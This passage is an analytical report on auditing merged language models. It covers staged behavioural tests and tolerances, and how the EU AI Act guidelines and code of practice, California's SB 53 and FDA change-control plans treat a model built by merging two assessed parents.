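| Targeted tests | Test known weak points, requests that draw on both parents, and a random sample of ordinary prompts | The interaction exceeds its tolerance, or the results are undecided |
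| After release | Watch for new failures and changes of use | An incident occurs, or the developer changes the recipe or the use |

Even after a good result in the comparison, the merge still has to pass the behavioural tests, but the auditor can reject it at any stage after finding one clearly unacceptable behaviour. The auditor should therefore start with the tests the merge is most likely to fail. *RiskBlend* (2026) orders tests of updated classifiers in this way, looking for inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The random sample is necessary because the other tests cover only places where the comparison or the earlier audits gave the auditor a reason to look.

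The auditor needs a rule for results that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Gong and Xu's method for diagnosing merges has three verdicts: a problem is absent, it is present, or the evidence is insufficient, in which case the method falls back on an ordinary one. They also fix what to compare before they look at the results. An auditor could use the same three verdicts by clearing a behaviour only if the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance, rejecting it only if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise leaving it undecided. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful requests, the interval ran from 0.2 to 2.2 points, so a tolerance of 3 points would clear the merge on this behaviour. A tolerance of 1 point would leave the result undecided, and the auditor would have to run more prompts or order a full audit.

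To find out what the procedure misses, the auditor can give a full audit to a random tenth of the merges that it would otherwise clear. If 30 percent of merges need a full audit anyway, this raises the average effort per merge from 65 to 72 units. By the rule of three, if 60 of these random audits find no serious fault, then probably fewer than 5 percent of cleared merges have one that a full audit can find. If the random audits do find faults, the auditor can use them to estimate the harm from missed failures, and tighten the conditions for clearing a merge or abandon the shorter procedure for that type of merge.

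## When do current rules accept a reduced assessment of a derivative model?

Suppose a company merges two language models, A and B, with coefficients of 0.5 and without any training. Both are fine-tunes of the same 70-billion-weight base model, and auditors have assessed both. None of the four sets of rules discussed here expressly allows the company to test the merged model less if its parents passed. The EU's code of practice comes closest, but it does not mention merging.

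### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps).

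The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

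The Commission estimates the training compute of a large language model as 6·P·D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. If the base was trained on 25 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.5 × 10¹³), or about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose fine-tuning each parent took another 10²³ FLOP. Parent A's total is then 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

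A linear merge takes about six operations per weight (two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions), or 4.2 × 10¹¹ in total. The threshold is about 8 trillion times higher. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ instead, or a third of 10²³ if the original model has no systemic risk. The merge is far below both.

The criterion can overlook a merge because the Commission assumes that a modification typically means training on more data. A company that merges A with B gets the effects of B's training without repeating it. The Commission also expects modifications that use a lot of compute to change a model significantly, but it does not claim that those using little compute leave it much the same. Choudhary and colleagues' merged model, for example, lost most of one parent's skill without any further training.

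An annex to the guidelines makes the calculation less certain. When a developer creates a model by merging weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the merged model's cumulative total. The Commission applies this rule when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, but does not explain whether the same compute also counts as "used for the modification", which could change the outcome.

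| Compute counted as the modification | Amount (FLOP) | Share of A's compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merging arithmetic | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | Almost zero | No |
| B's fine-tuning | 10²³ | About 1% | No |
| All of B's training, including the base | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | 100% | Yes |

The last reading seems strained, because the base was trained once, before either parent existed. Under the other two, the company stays below the threshold.

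The threshold is only indicative, and the European Commission requires a case-by-case assessment, so a merge that removed A's refusals could still count as a significant change in systemic risk even if it fell below the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* treats the threshold more like a fixed limit, stating that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed it. Neither reading is final, because the guidelines are not binding, the Commission can revise them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

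If the company becomes the provider and A has systemic risk, the merged model is presumed to have it too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. It can limit its technical documentation to the modification, but the guidelines do not similarly limit the risk assessment. If the company does not become the provider, it has no duty under these rules to assess the merged model, but this does not mean that anyone has accepted the parents' audits as a substitute. The company may still have separate duties for any AI system it builds with the model.

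Different rules apply if the provider of A and B merges them itself. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, because techniques such as merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing the risk throughout that lifecycle, which would include the merge. An outside company could produce the same file without having this duty.

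### Similarly safe or safer models

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. The code was still current on 28 October 2026, when the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one of the commitments in the safety and security chapter.

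The chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), allows less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". A signatory decides this separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, received the report. Alternatively, it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025.
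2. The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

Under the alternative in the first condition, an older parent can qualify without having gone through the chapter's assessment. A company that merges downloaded models could find the second condition hard to meet. The chapter presumes that a signatory has sufficient knowledge if it developed the reference model, or if it has the weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment. Public weight files alone are not enough for that presumption to apply.

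The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

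The signatory must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and must justify the claim in its report to the AI Office. A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent external evaluations for that risk, and the signatory does not have to give outside researchers free access for monitoring it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also does not have to update the report every six months or publish a summary of it.

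The signatory still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and write the report. The clause therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. This is a significant loss for a merge, because outside evaluators might try requests that the developer did not think of.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, illustrates the clause with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it could rely on the clause for Sonnet. This comparison is fairly natural because Sonnet is the smaller model. A merged model has no obvious rank relative to its parents, because it may be more capable than A in one field and than B in another.

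Suppose A scores 60 on a biology test and 40 on a hacking test, B scores 45 and 55, and the merge scores 55 and 50. A outscores the merge only in biology, and B outscores it only in hacking. The chapter compares one model version with another, so the signatory cannot treat A and B together as a single reference model. Because the status applies to one risk at a time, the signatory might use A as the reference for biology and B for hacking. The chapter does not address this, and neither parent's assessment covered a model that combines both sets of skills.

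In the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the benchmark condition covers general capabilities as well as capabilities specific to the risk, while the PDF mentions only relevant benchmarks. Under the web copy's wording, it would be harder to use A as the reference for a merge that achieved its purpose by becoming generally more capable than A.

### Which conditions a comparison could support

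An auditor's comparison gives the best support for the benchmark condition. The auditor can give the merge and the reference the same questions and calculate the largest gain consistent with the results. On a 500-question test, if 17.6 percent of answers change, as they did in the compressed model described earlier, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Equal scores would then be compatible with a real gain of about 3 points. The chapter gives no figure for a negligible margin, so the signatory would have to justify one.

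Comparing a merge with its parents can more easily show that it fails the condition on known differences than that it meets it. A lost refusal, or a large interaction in the four-model test, is a known difference that could increase the risk. Proof of the recipe rules out only undeclared changes. A signatory who never looked for differences would have fewer to report, but that would be a poor reason to grant the status, and the signatory would still have to consider any other reasonable grounds for concern.

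The condition on foreseeable ways harm could occur is the hardest to support. Decoding each parent's changes may suggest new dangers, such as A's chemistry knowledge combined with B's weaker refusals. Finding no such dangers is only weak evidence that there are none, because the decoding methods have not been tested on such merges.

If the reference model stops qualifying, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessment work it skipped. A fault discovered in one parent could therefore reopen the assessments of many merges at once.

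A provider that merges its own models may also be able to avoid repeating the parts of a model's earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Records of the training data would probably qualify, but A's refusal rate would not if the merge had changed it. If the merge materially undermines the earlier reasons for accepting the risk, the provider must update its report and complete the full assessment process before releasing the change.

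The Commission can now enforce these duties. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, two areas where the clause reduces work. The requests do not show how the Commission would judge a merge.

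### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The parents in the example were trained with about a tenth of that, so the law would not cover their merge.

Suppose instead that training the base model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and its developer merged two fine-tuned versions of it. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers topics including intended uses and restrictions. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

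The law sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification. Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The developer could therefore count a merge as substantial because it changes the model's behaviour, even if the merge used almost no compute. It could also choose a criterion that does not cover merges, since the law does not mention them.

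The law is less clear about a company that merges other developers' frontier models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which seems to exclude a company that only merges. However, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so someone could argue that the definition covers such a company.

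SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and has no equivalent of the EU's reference model. If a merge is not a substantial modification, the developer does not have to publish a new transparency report for it. This does not mean California accepts the parents' assessments as evidence that the merge is safe.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some that use AI. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the agency finalised guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices. A manufacturer submits a plan specifying future changes when it asks for permission to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

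The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This third part is the closest any of the four sets of rules comes to addressing interaction.

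The procedure would not apply to the chat models in the example, because merging them does not make them medical devices. A comparable medical case would be a manufacturer that fine-tunes separate versions of a device for detecting tumours on scans at two hospitals. In its plan, the manufacturer could propose merging these versions with coefficients between 0.4 and 0.6, and releasing the merge only if it missed no more than a set share of tumours in 2,000 new scans. The plan would not cover a merge with a coefficient of 0.8 or with a third parent.

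The FDA's guidance does not discuss merging weights, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the agency that the plan was specific enough and the tests adequate. An authorised plan would let the manufacturer release each merge without a new regulatory review, provided the merge passed the plan's tests. The staged procedure described earlier also fixes tests and tolerances in advance, but no regulator has approved it. Adequate tests would be harder to write for a general-purpose chat model than for a device with one intended use, because users can ask a chat model for almost anything.
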